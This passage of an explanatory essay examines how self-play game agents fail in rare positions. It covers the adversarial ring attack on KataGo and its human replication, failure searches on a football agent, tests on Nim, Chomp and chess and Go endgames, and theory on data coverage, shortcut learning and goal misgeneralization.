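The game records on that page also show how heavily the adversary relies on the ring. In ten sample games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits, it won eight, seven by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. The expert's review of ten games the adversary lost found a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in every one. In four, the adversary missed a chance to capture the ring. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but often with moves it might have played anyway to finish off a won game, so an escape isn't good evidence that it had detected the danger.

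The attack also works on programs the adversary never trained against. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that play better than any human. Those rates are low, but Gleave and colleagues estimate that the best human players would struggle to win 1% of games against these programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage, because its search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than its actual opponent's.

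David Wu, KataGo's author, has set up ring positions by hand and found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all misjudge them badly. So the low win rates are probably due more to the difficulty of getting an unfamiliar opponent to build a ring than to any better understanding of rings. In separate work, Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind trained an opponent that beat a copy of AlphaZero in 65% of games at 800 visits, which suggests that KataGo isn't unusual in having weaknesses of some kind.

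### The attack in human hands

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, studied the adversary's games and then tried its strategy himself, without a computer's help during play. On the online server KGS he played JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. It was the strongest program available there at the time. He won 14 of 15 games, according to *Human games*, another page on the project's website. In the game he lost, he captured the ring as planned, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

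He then gave the program a head start of nine stones and still won. A top human player with that advantage would beat any opponent almost every time. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Other people have since used rings to beat several more programs, including FineArt and Sai.

A person can therefore learn the strategy from game records. This rules out the possibility that the adversary had merely memorised one winning sequence of moves, or that it depended on an exact arrangement of stones that one network happens to misplay.

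The adversary beats KataGo, which normally beats even strong human players, but the adversary itself is weak at Go and loses to novices. Tony Wang, a novice, played it twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played over 2,300 games against the public on KGS over a month and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank.

The adversary was at a slight disadvantage in these games against people, because its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of its human opponent's. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the adversary also does poorly against versions of KataGo it didn't train on. That's a reasonable guess, but they haven't tested it.

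### Could the same thing happen to a person?

Perhaps any player would lose to an opponent that had practised against a copy of them. In an online discussion that Wu joined, one commenter imagined a perfect simulator of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Someone who played millions of games against it could surely find a way to beat it, and it would be strange to conclude from this that Carlsen doesn't understand chess.

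The objection is correct about the 97% win rate. KataGo's weights were frozen, so it would lose to the same trap in the thousandth game as in the first. Carlsen would change his play after a loss or two, but a copy of him that couldn't learn might also lose nearly every game to an opponent trained to beat it. The win rate therefore reflects both a weakness and the inability to learn from losing, and comparing KataGo with people who can learn is unfair in the same way as in the Atari study.

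The objection applies less well to Pelrine's results, because he had no simulator and beat programs that the adversary had never practised on. A trap fitted to one copy of Carlsen would probably not work on most other grandmasters, but the ring works on programs that different teams trained separately, so the weakness seems to come from the way they learn.

The kind of mistake the victim makes also matters. A specialist might beat the copy of Carlsen with a deep idea in an opening he likes, which other grandmasters would miss too. But KataGo loses a huge group because it fails to make a simple defensive move, even though it has dozens of turns to do so.

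People may have such blind spots too. They share optical illusions, and a long enough search might turn up a Go position that nearly every professional misjudges, but no one has a faithful copy of a professional to run that search on. Even the claim that people judge rings correctly rests mostly on one expert's judgement, supported by the novices' wins. Researchers could easily test it properly by showing players of different strengths positions with intact and broken rings and asking whether the group is in danger.

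### Wu's explanation: counting liberties around a ring

Wu thinks the network has learned a way of counting liberties that works on nearly every group but fails on large rings.

KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board receives information only from the points right next to it. Information from further away has to pass from neighbour to neighbour over many layers. A natural way to count a group's liberties is for each stone to add its own liberties to a running total received from one side and pass the sum to the other.

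Suppose a group has four stones, with one in the middle and the others to its west, north and east. The west stone touches two liberties and the other three stones touch one each, with none shared, so the group has five. The west stone sends 2 to the middle stone, and the north and east stones each send 1. The middle stone adds its own liberty and gets 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5. It sends the west stone this total without the west stone's own 2, which is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The west stone adds its 2 and also gets 5. The method gives the right answer at every stone because the count for each liberty can reach a stone by only one route.

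On a ring there are two routes. In this diagram X is black, O is white and a dot is an empty point.

```
O O O . O O O O
O X X X X X X O
O X O O O O X O
O X O . O O X .
O X O O . O X O
O X O O O O X O
O X X X X X X O
O O O O . O O O
```

The black ring has 20 stones and three liberties, all on the outside. The white group inside has two eyes and is safe. If the white stones outside are safe too, White needs three more moves to capture the ring.

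A black stone that touches no liberty itself receives a total of 3 from each direction around the loop, but both totals count the same three liberties. Adding them gives 6. If the totals go round once more, each comes back as 6 and the sum is 12. A count of 12 implies that the player has plenty of time to defend the group, when with only three liberties the player may need to act now.

Replacing one of the ring's stones with a white stone gives the black group two ends. The totals then stop circulating around the ring, and the count is right again.

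The correct method would keep track of which liberties it had already counted, which takes extra memory. Wu points out that programmers often forget the same check and write code that works on branching structures but fails on loops. Counting without the check would usually give the right answer in training, where groups almost never form large rings.

Wu estimates that large rings of stones that aren't already safe for other reasons occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. In professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are extremely common, and a few network layers are enough to cover a whole one.

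His best evidence comes from editing positions. When he breaks the ring but keeps the inner group surrounded, KataGo's misjudgement consistently disappears. This counts against the rival idea that a living group inside another group is enough to cause the error. Wang and colleagues made even smaller edits. In one position from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring without affecting any group's liberties, the best next moves or who was winning, yet the evaluations of many KataGo versions changed dramatically.

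They also found that a few parts of the network's 26th layer responded very differently to intact and broken rings. When they moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, those parts showed no unusual response. Board size also fits this explanation, since the adversary wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12, the same sizes on which it builds its rings.

This evidence makes it fairly certain that the ring itself triggers the error. The evidence that double counting is the reason is weaker, since nobody has found the running totals inside the network. KataGo may also get the liberties of other kinds of groups wrong. Partway through its training, the adversary was beating a version of KataGo that played without search. It did this by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not rings. That attack failed once KataGo could search, perhaps because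 the danger was only a move or two away.

Wu said he was more than 70% confident that the main reason for the failure is this kind of network combined with the scarcity of rings in training, even if he has the details of the counting wrong. He had no idea whether a transformer, a type of network that can compare distant points directly, would do better.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained a transformer to professional strength and found that ring attacks beat it too, so the failure doesn't require a convolutional network. The transformer may have learned its own faulty way of counting, since rings are just as rare in its training. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an agent that only plays an equal opponent with the same habits has little reason to explore positions with rings.

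Rarity is therefore the part of Wu's explanation that has held up best, but large rings may have been rare only as a share of the games KataGo trained on. KataGo played about 57 million training games. If only one in 10,000 contained a large ring, a tenth of Wu's upper limit, that is still more than 5,000 games. Few people will see that many rings in a lifetime, but a person who knows the capture rule can count the liberties of the first ring they see. KataGo's value network learns from results, and a few thousand games among 57 million have little effect on its average error. Wu has since added ring positions to KataGo's training, which helped against this adversary but not against a retrained one.

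### An automated search for weaknesses in football

Training an adversary takes a lot of compute and tends to produce one attack at a time. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, looked for many weaknesses at once by searching for starting positions that the agent handles badly. Their method, MADRID, needs no access to the agent's network. They tested it on TiZero, which controls a team's ten outfield players in a simulated football game and had trained for 45 days, largely by self-play.

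MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and groups starting positions by which cell the ball is in. It compares TiZero with 51 other players: 48 earlier versions of TiZero and the game's three built-in bots. For each cell and each comparison player, it keeps the starting position in which TiZero has looked worst so far.

1. Pick a stored position and shift the ball and the footballers slightly at random.
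2. Let the comparison player play against TiZero from there, for at most 128 steps of a game that normally lasts 3,000. The result is +1 if it scores first, −1 if TiZero does and 0 if nobody scores.
3. Let TiZero play against itself from the same position, and score the side that the comparison player had in the same way.
4. Subtract the second result from the first, and average the difference over four repetitions. If the average is higher than that of the position stored for the cell, keep the new position instead.

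Suppose an older, usually weaker version of TiZero scores from a position where the current version, playing the same side, does not. The difference in their scores is 1 − 0 = 1. This proves that there is a better way to play the position than the current version's, even if the perfect move is unknown.

On random starting positions, TiZero did better than the comparison players. In the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker player did better than TiZero about 90% of the time, and the comparison players scored against TiZero within the 128 steps in about 70%. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because football involves a lot of luck and MADRID keeps the highest of many averages over four tries, some of which will be high by chance.

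In recorded games, TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, which gives the other team a free kick. It shot from narrow angles when it could have moved to a better spot, and sometimes it shot into its own goal for no visible reason.

Samvelyan and colleagues take the offside passes as a sign that TiZero lacks a deep understanding of the rules. They may be right, but the comparison player in their example avoids the mistake by running at the goal instead of passing, and it might do that without understanding offside either. The positions may also be unfair tests, because MADRID can put footballers almost anywhere, including in arrangements that no real match would produce. Some of the failures it finds may therefore be out-of-distribution, like a road full of parked cars in Freeway, and provide little evidence about rare situations in normal play.

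An attacker who walks with the ball can get past three of TiZero's defenders and score, without any strange arrangement of players. TiZero's footballers always sprint, and its defenders mostly try to block an opponent instead of tackling. In self-play, TiZero's opponents sprinted too, so its defenders probably had very little practice against anyone who walked.

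## Games in which the correct move can be calculated

When TiZero concedes a goal, nobody can say for certain which pass was the mistake, because nobody knows the best way to play football. Most positions in chess and Go have the same problem. Researchers at the University of Alberta (2024) said in a talk that, in openings and middle games, "No human or computer knows what perfect play is".

Some games, such as tic-tac-toe, are small enough for a computer to solve every position by working backwards from the end, and a few have a formula that gives the correct move directly. In these games, researchers can mark any move right or wrong. They can also choose which positions to test, including ones the agent would almost never reach in its own play, and count how often it fails there.

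### Nim and its rule

Nim is a game for two players with several heaps of counters. On each turn, a player takes one or more counters from a single heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

A player can find out who is winning by calculating the **nim-sum**. To do this, the player writes the heap sizes in binary, one above the other, then puts a 1 under each column that has an odd number of 1s and a 0 under the others. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the calculation looks like this.

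```
1    0 0 0 1
3    0 0 1 1
5    0 1 0 1
7    0 1 1 1
9    1 0 0 1
     -------
     1 0 0 1   = 9
```

If the nim-sum is zero, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise that player can win by making the nim-sum zero. Here, the only move that does this is taking the whole heap of 9.

Written in binary, heaps of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3 have two 1s in every column, so the nim-sum is zero and the player to move loses. Any move changes only one heap, which leaves an odd number of 1s in at least one column, and the opponent can always make every column even again. The empty board also has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps restoring zero eventually takes the last counter.

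### What an AlphaZero-style agent learned

Nim is an impartial game, meaning both players have the same moves available in any position, whereas in chess each player can move only their own pieces. Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style agents on Nim with five, six and seven heaps (*Impartial Games*, 2022; published in *Machine Learning* in 2026). The five-heap game starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The six-heap game adds a heap of 11, and the seven-heap game also adds one of 13.

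Zhou and Riis used an LSTM, a type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. The search used 50, 60 or 100 visits per move, depending on the number of heaps. During training, they checked the policy and the value network against the nim-sum. They also rated each new version by playing it against all the earlier ones.

The value network correctly classified positions as winning or losing about 90% of the time with five heaps and just over 60% with six, but its accuracy stayed near 50% with seven. With five heaps, the policy's top-ranked move was a winning one far more often than a random move, but with seven it was hardly more often. The ratings rose quickly with five heaps, rose more slowly with six, and levelled off after about 420 rounds of training with seven.

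A network that called every position a win would also score 90% on the five-heap game. Zhou and Riis tested all 3,840 positions, and only 384 are losing by the nim-sum rule. With seven heaps, about 94% of all positions are wins, so a score near 50% is much worse than always answering "win". Training did not favor that answer, because the players in self-play take turns and one of them loses, so about half the training positions are labeled "loss". The policy results are therefore better evidence of what the agents learned.

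The policy's accuracy varied between similar positions. In the five-heap starting position, it gave a probability of 97.9% to the winning move, which is taking the whole heap of 9. If the heap of 7 has only 5 counters left, the winning move is to take 7 from the heap of 9, but the policy gave 97.4% to taking 8. Search didn't correct this error. The reported percentages imply that the program tried the winning move only once in its first 65,536 visits, and it still hadn't chosen that move after 4 million.

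This position is one move away from the start, but it arises only if the first player makes a mistake. An agent that has learned to open by taking the 9 will rarely see this position, in which the 9 is still there, though a person would think it looks almost the same as the opening.

With seven heaps, the agent also sees far fewer examples of each position. Zhou and Riis collected 100 games of self-play for each update. Over 500 updates, with games of typical length, that gives about 130 training examples per possible position with five heaps but only about one with seven. An agent that merely memorised positions would get worse in the same way. The results therefore show that the network did not find the general rule, but not that more training would fail to produce it.

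### Why results alone teach so little about parity

Each digit of the nim-sum depends on whether a count is odd or even, which is called its **parity**. Parity is unusually hard to learn from examples because counting only some of the items does not help predict whether the total is odd or even.

Suppose someone covers the largest heap in the five-heap game, which can hold anything from 0 to 9 counters. Whatever the other four heaps are, exactly one of those ten sizes makes the nim-sum zero. If all ten are equally likely, the player to move has a 10% chance of being in a losing position, and looking at the other four heaps doesn't change that at all. (Covering a smaller heap may leave some information, because the visible heaps can already guarantee a win.)

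In chess and Go, seeing only part of the board still helps predict the winner. If a corner of a Go board is covered, the player who is ahead on the rest is still more likely to win. A network can therefore start with a crude rule, such as counting territory, and improve it gradually. In Nim with five heaps, a network that handles four perfectly but ignores the largest predicts the winner no better than one that ignores all five, so training has no crude rule to improve.

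Self-play adds wrong labels to the training data. Early in training, both sides play almost at random, so a player often loses from a winning position, and the program stores that position as a loss. In earlier experiments, Zhou and Riis found that a modest share of wrong labels could make a network no better than guessing at predicting the parity of moderately long strings.

### Is the network or self-play to blame?

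In one of two control experiments on the five-heap game, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a table that had a separate entry for every position, and left the rest of the training the same. The table's policy reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the network's. Self-play had therefore visited enough positions and produced good enough labels for a learner with no need to generalise. The network's lower accuracy with the same kind of training suggests that the network was the problem. However, the table was no better than the network at estimating values.

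In the other experiment, they changed the rules so that one player could take only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9 and the other only from the heaps of 3 and 7. Parity no longer matters. The best plan is to take one counter at a time to outlast the opponent, and the agent learned it within ten rounds.

This shows that the program works and that the network can read the board. It is weaker evidence that parity makes ordinary Nim hard, because "always take one" is about as simple as a strategy can be. A better control would be a game without parity whose best move still depends on all the heaps.

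The experiments were also small. Fifty thousand games is about a thousandth of what AlphaZero played in chess, and Zhou and Riis tried only one type of network. They say they didn't set out to prove that AlphaZero-style agents can't master Nim.

### Showing the network the previous position

Nim can be much easier for a network to learn when the input includes the previous position. Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, trained networks on Nim with 20 heaps, using a million examples labelled with the correct move. A network that saw both the current and previous positions learned to reply correctly, but one that saw only the current position did badly.

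The best move in Nim depends only on the current heaps, but knowing the previous position makes it easier to calculate. Suppose a player leaves heaps of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3, which have a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent reduces one of the 4s to 1. In binary, that heap changes from 100 to 001, so its first and last digits flip. Every column had an even number of 1s before, so those two columns now have an odd number. The player can make them even again, without counting the columns, by flipping the same two digits in the other 4, which means taking 3 counters from it.

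This works only if the previous position had a nim-sum of zero. A network that relies on it can maintain a winning position but can't judge an unfamiliar one from scratch. Because Riis supplied the correct answers, the experiment doesn't show that self-play would find the method, but it does show that part of the difficulty is how much the network has to compute in one go. Riis also proves that a restricted class of shallow networks can't compute parity on boards of every size, but ordinary networks, including the ones he trained, fall outside that class.

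### People rarely find the rule either

Like the agent, people often fail to work out how to solve Nim. Rabinowitz, in *Nim, Human Learning, and Teaching Mathematics*, describes an experiment with five rows of counters in which no participant solved the game in 60 attempts, though most improved. McKinney and van Huyck (2013), in *Eureka Learning*, had people play a series of similar games of varying complexity, and classified 35% of them as having discovered an effective rule of thumb, which is less demanding than finding the nim-sum.

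The people had 60 games of practice and the agent had 50,000, so these experiments don't show which would find the rule first with equal practice. The clearer difference is that people can be told the rule. Someone who learns it in five minutes can play perfectly with 70 heaps by working out each move on paper, given enough time. The agent has to learn from the results of its games because its training provides no way to explain the rule to it.

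### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A **champion** gets the best possible result against any opponent when the game begins from its normal starting position. An **expert** finds the best move in every legal position.

Their example is a game with one heap of 2 counters and, say, 100 heaps of 1. The first player should take both counters from the heap of 2. After that, every move removes one whole heap, so neither player has any real choice and the second player runs out of moves first. An agent can therefore become a champion by memorising a single move. To be an expert, it would also have to know what to do when the heap of 2 remains and any number of the other heaps are gone, which depends on whether the number of heaps of 1 left is odd or even.

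A champion can therefore play badly in a large number of positions, as long as it can keep the game from reaching them. This is harder in games where the opponent has more influence over which positions arise. KataGo isn't a champion by this definition, because the ring attack beats it starting from an empty board.

An agent can earn a high rating against its earlier versions without reaching either level. Riis describes the Nim agents as "becoming competitive while missing optimal moves across many positions" in Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026).

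### Connect Four and Chomp

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tested AlphaZero-style agents on two other games with known answers. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows and try to get four in a row. In Chomp, players take turns picking a square on a rectangular grid and removing it together with everything below it and to its right. The player who has to take the poisoned square in the top left corner loses.

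On square Chomp boards, the agent chose a winning move whenever it had one in the games examined. A simple winning plan for these boards is to take the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, and then answer each of the opponent's moves in one with the same move in the other. Rectangular boards have no such simple plan, and the agent usually made a mistake on its first move.

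Kong and colleagues then trained a second version of the agent, which also learned from an exact solver's recommended moves. The table shows how often each version chose one of the solver's best moves in full games against itself and in positions reached by random moves. The Chomp figures include only positions where a winning move existed.

| Game and test | Standard agent | Trained with solver's moves |
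|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, full games | 79% | 85% |
| Connect Four, random positions | 59% | 77% |
| Chomp 9 × 10, full games | 61% | 95% |
| Chomp 9 × 10, random positions | 50% | 100% |
| Chomp 10 × 11, full games | 47% | 100% |
| Chomp 10 × 11, random positions | 40% | 83% |

On the 10 by 11 board, the second version played all 60 of its games without a mistake but missed the win in six of 35 winning positions chosen at random. It seems able to win full games without being able to find the right move in every position, though even its ability to win is uncertain because it played only against itself.

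The improvement in Chomp also makes it harder to blame the network's design. Both versions used the same design, so the network could represent much better play than self-play alone had taught it. Kong and colleagues suspect that the training signal is too weak. In Connect Four, the player to move won from 14% of the positions that were lost according to the solver, because the opponent then blundered. Self-play training counts each of those wins as evidence that a losing position is good.

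Zhou and Riis blame the network, while Kong and colleagues blame the training signal. Both could be right, because a network needs cleaner examples to learn a rule that is hard for it to represent, and self-play produces clean examples only once the agent already plays well.

Riis's remedy did not work in Chomp. The agent given the three latest positions as input matched the solver 48% of the time on the 9 by 10 board, compared with 61% for the standard agent. A move in Chomp can remove a large block of squares, so comparing two positions doesn't reveal the right reply the way it does in Nim.

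The Connect Four figures may slightly overstate the number of mistakes, because the solver scores quick wins and slow losses higher, so some moves counted as mistakes may have kept the win. The random tests used only 34 to 56 positions per game. Kong and colleagues mention "perfect play in Chomp and near-perfect play in Connect Four" in their abstract for the ICML machine-learning conference, but the detailed results don't support either claim. Every Connect Four game contained at least one mistake, even with the solver's help.

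### Chess endgames with known answers

Nim and Chomp are obscure, and researchers trained these agents on modest budgets. They can test a much stronger program on chess endgames. An **endgame tablebase** lists the result of perfect play, and the moves that achieve it, for every chess position with up to a certain number of pieces. Complete tablebases exist for up to seven pieces, including the kings.

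Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, and they left out positions where no mistake was possible. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) studies human blunders using the same kind of definition.

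Haque extended the test to five pieces in a thesis with the same title (Haque, 2021). These are the strong network's error rates.

| Pieces on the board | No search | 400 visits | 1,600 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.009% | 0 | 0 |
| Four | 0.23% | 0.003% | 0.0004% |
| Five (queen and rook against queen) | 1.86% | 0.086% | 0.028% |

With four pieces, Leela made 47,581 mistakes in 20.6 million positions without search, and 89 with 1,600 visits. It is therefore close to an expert in these endgames, a very different result from seven-heap Nim. The error rate jumps at five pieces partly because Haque picked a difficult endgame. A low error rate in endgames doesn't rule out serious blind spots in positions with more pieces, and Zhou and Riis show Leela missing a forced mate even after a long search.

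Some of the remaining errors are in endgames that people learn early. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) tested Leela at a lower strength to match its rival, Stockfish. Without search, Leela gave up the win in 173 of 18,081 positions with a king and queen against a lone king. Haque's stronger network made no mistakes in that endgame, so more training can remove errors of this kind.

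### Go endgames

KataGo misses some winning moves in Go puzzles with known answers. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested it on 22 endgame problems in which safe stones divide the board into separate small fights, so that a solver can calculate the best move. White can win each problem by half a point. KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58% of the problems without search and in 74% with 100 visits.

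KataGo found a winning move 98% of the time with 100 visits on a larger set of mostly easier positions, made by playing out some of the problems. But one mistake can lose a game, and when KataGo played against the solver from those positions, it kept the win in only 90.8% of games, even with 500 visits per move.

Husna and Müller found that KataGo struggled with long corridors where several moves have nearly the same value, and often chose a simple capture worth slightly less. KataGo's training mainly rewards winning, and such a small loss rarely changes who wins an ordinary game, so training does little to correct the error. The test problems, which require the best move, come from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames and are unlike most real games.

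Programs that don't learn through self-play also play imperfectly. Husna and Müller recall that when researchers solved the board game Awari, two top programs that people had thought almost perfect turned out to choose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

### Are mistakes more common in rare positions?

Haque's thesis comes closest to testing this directly. She grouped endgame positions by how many moves perfect play takes to reach checkmate, and drawn positions by how long a player could hold out after a losing move. Without search, Leela made more mistakes in the groups that contained few positions, even when checkmate was only a few moves away. In the endgame of queen against rook, only about 3.5% of positions are draws, and Leela made mistakes in 2% of the draws but only 0.15% of the wins.

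Having few examples in training would produce this result, but Haque counted positions in the tablebase, not in Leela's training games. A type of position can be rare in the tablebase and still come up often in play. Drawing with a rook against a queen may also just be difficult. Haque suggests counting how often each group occurs in self-play, which would show whether the groups that are rare in the tablebase are also rare in training.

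With 400 visits, the link between scarcity and error disappeared. The remaining mistakes in queen against rook were all in positions far from checkmate, where the search couldn't reach the end of the game and still relied on the network's values.

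## What theory says about situations missing from training

Leela made more mistakes in the smaller groups of endgame positions. Training doesn't prevent this, because it keeps the average error low, and the average can be low even when the error in rare situations is high.

### The coverage bound

Suppose an agent trains on a mix of situations p, in which situation s has the share p(s), and then meets a different mix q. Let e(s) be its error in situation s, such as the chance that it throws away a won game there. The error can't be negative. The average error under the new mix is

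Σ q(s) e(s) = Σ [q(s)/p(s)] p(s) e(s) ≤ C Σ p(s) e(s),

where C is the largest value of q(s)/p(s). The first step multiplies and divides by p(s). The second replaces every ratio with the largest one, which can't make the sum smaller because no term is negative. So the new average error is at most C times the training average.

Now suppose one type of position makes up 0.1% of training, the average training error is 0.05%, and an opponent always steers the game to that type. Its share rises from 0.1% to 100%, so C is 1,000 and the bound allows an error of up to 50%. An agent that errs in half of these rare positions and nowhere else reaches that limit, since its average training error is 0.1% × 50% = 0.05%. A test on ordinary positions would find one mistake in 2,000, but the agent would err half the time against this opponent. C is higher still if the opponent can also pick the worst positions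 of that type. If a type never occurs in training, C is infinite and the bound allows any error.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, use this inequality to work out how much recorded data an agent needs. For one standard method, their upper bound on the error in a policy's estimated score is proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of recorded moves. If C rises from 1 to 1,000, the same guarantee therefore requires a thousand times as much data.

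The bound is often far too pessimistic, because training on one situation also changes the agent's outputs in others. Most of the exact positions AlphaZero faces never appeared in its training, so C is infinite if each position counts separately, yet it plays them very well. Jiang and Xie describe a tighter version that compares errors instead of frequencies. It measures how much larger the error can be under q than under p, for any function the learner could end up with.

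Suppose a learner can value a chess position only by adding up a fixed worth for each piece. It can learn the worth of a rook from positions with an extra rook, and the worth of a bishop from positions with an extra bishop. It can then value a position with both, even if it has never seen one, and it will be right if piece values add up. But chess players consider two bishops together worth more than twice one bishop, so this learner would misjudge some positions however much data it had. KataGo's way of counting liberties may be a similar case, since it seems to work on nearly every group except large rings. Nobody knows how to calculate the tighter ratio for a network the size of KataGo's.

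### When two rules fit the same data

If two rules give the same answer in every situation the agent visits in training, they have the same training error, and more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. Something other than the data must then determine which rule the agent learns. In ordinary Pong, for example, "follow the ball" and "follow the other paddle" nearly always give the same answer.

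Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what determines which goal an agent pursues when its training fits more than one. They trained agents to reach one object in small mazes. Training an agent to reach a red cross, for example, fits both "go to crosses" and "go to red things". They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

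Shape generally mattered more than colour. The agents' choices were also orderly, even though training had never required them to choose between two rewarded objects. Using one score per object for each agent, Brown and Young could predict the more popular object in about 90% of held-out pairs. When they trained agents on two goals in turn, preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, and swapping the order could change the final preferences considerably.

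Networks tend to learn whichever rule is easier to learn. The 2021 study *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* gave image networks several cues that all predicted the right answer, and found that the networks relied more on some cues, such as colour, than on others, such as orientation. Its explanation is that many more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complicated ones.

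Networks can favor a cue that is easy to learn over one that is more reliable. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built artificial data with one cue that was easy to pick up and another that predicted the answer better. Linear models were fairly unbiased, but adding a single hidden layer made networks rely too much on the easy cue. This preference isn't fixed, though. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) shifted networks from one cue to another by changing only the activation function, the small calculation that each unit applies to its input.

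What if the data contain a few exceptions to the easy rule? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the data. The cost of a rule is

L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct its mistakes. Suppose the proper rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the shortcut, and each exception costs the shortcut 10 bits. The proper rule becomes cheaper after 100 exceptions. If one example in 1,000 is an exception, that takes 100,000 examples. If there are no exceptions, it never happens.

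In experiments with coloured handwritten digits, Marty and colleagues found that networks switched from classifying by colour to classifying by shape as the data grew, much as the theory predicted. If KataGo worked the same way, the number of rings in its training data would matter, not their share of it, and several thousand ring games might have been enough to teach it the correct rule. One possible reason they weren't is that a ring counts as an exception only if a player captures it. In self-play, KataGo probably evaluated the ring as safe for both sides, so the attacker would not have tried to capture it, and the game's result would have matched the mistaken evaluation.

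Training can also stop too early to correct a rare mistake. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe a mouse that looks for cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Suppose the cheese is somewhere else in one maze in 1,000, and scores run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. If training accepts any policy within 0.002 of the best average score, it accepts this mouse. The paper's theorem shows that training can accept such a policy, but not how often it would produce one.

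The proposed remedy is to train on the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If its shortfall is tiny in the worst maze, its average shortfall is tiny for any mix of mazes. This guarantee requires a way to find the worst maze. In Go, the rules score any finished game correctly, but finding the positions that KataGo misjudges took a research project.

### Not knowing which world it is

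A person who is unsure what to do can play it safe or look for more information. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) show in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that standard training may teach an agent to do neither.

Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. The robot trains in a limited number of zoos and learns to read all of their maps perfectly, so reading the map is the best policy in those zoos and the one it learns. If it can read only 80% of the maps in new zoos, looking through the windows would work better, but nothing in training rewarded that.

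The map shows exactly where the otters are, but the robot can't be sure how to read a new map, because many different ways of reading maps fit all the ones it trained on. Ghosh and colleagues prove that doing as well as possible in new situations means solving a problem with hidden information, where the hidden part is which of the possible worlds consistent with its training the agent is in.

The best action in such a problem may not be the best action in any of the possible worlds. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds and two buttons. The first button gives a reward of +1 in one world and −2 in the other, and the second button does the reverse. Doing nothing gives 0. An agent that knew which world it was in would always press the button that gives +1. If it doesn't know, each press gives −0.5 on average, so an agent with no memory should do nothing. An agent that can remember rewards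 should usually press one button once to learn which world it is in, then keep pressing the button that gives +1. An agent trained in only one of the worlds would learn neither of these policies.

Ghosh and colleagues saw a real agent fail in this way. They trained DQN to label pictures of clothing, with a penalty for each wrong guess, and let it keep guessing until it was right. On new pictures, it kept repeating the same wrong guess. Two other agents, one that guessed at random after a mistake and one that tried its next most likely label, did better on new pictures. All three did equally well in training, because an agent that labels a picture correctly on its first guess doesn't need to guess again.

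They also tested a method that trains four policies on overlapping sets of game levels and penalises them for disagreeing. The final agent can choose any action that at least one of the four favours. On new levels of four video games, it beat the standard algorithm PPO in three and matched it in the fourth. Part of the gain came from combining several policies, but the full method did better than combining policies alone.

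An agent that accounts for its uncertainty can also work with less data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) proves that averaging over the possible environments that fit the data requires weaker coverage than guarding against the worst of them.

In the games KataGo lost, a player who was far ahead but unsure about a ring could have used one move to make it safe, losing a few points at most. KataGo didn't do this because its value network estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. A correct estimate, or a less extreme one, could have led it to protect the ring, but self-play hadn't trained the network to produce either in these positions.

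### What self-play guarantees

Go and chess are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

George Brown proposed this procedure, **fictitious play**, in 1951. In every round, each player finds the best response to the average of everything the other has played so far. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) states Julia Robinson's 1951 theorem that, as the rounds go on, the **exploitability** of each player's average strategy, meaning the amount a perfect opponent could gain against it, shrinks to zero.

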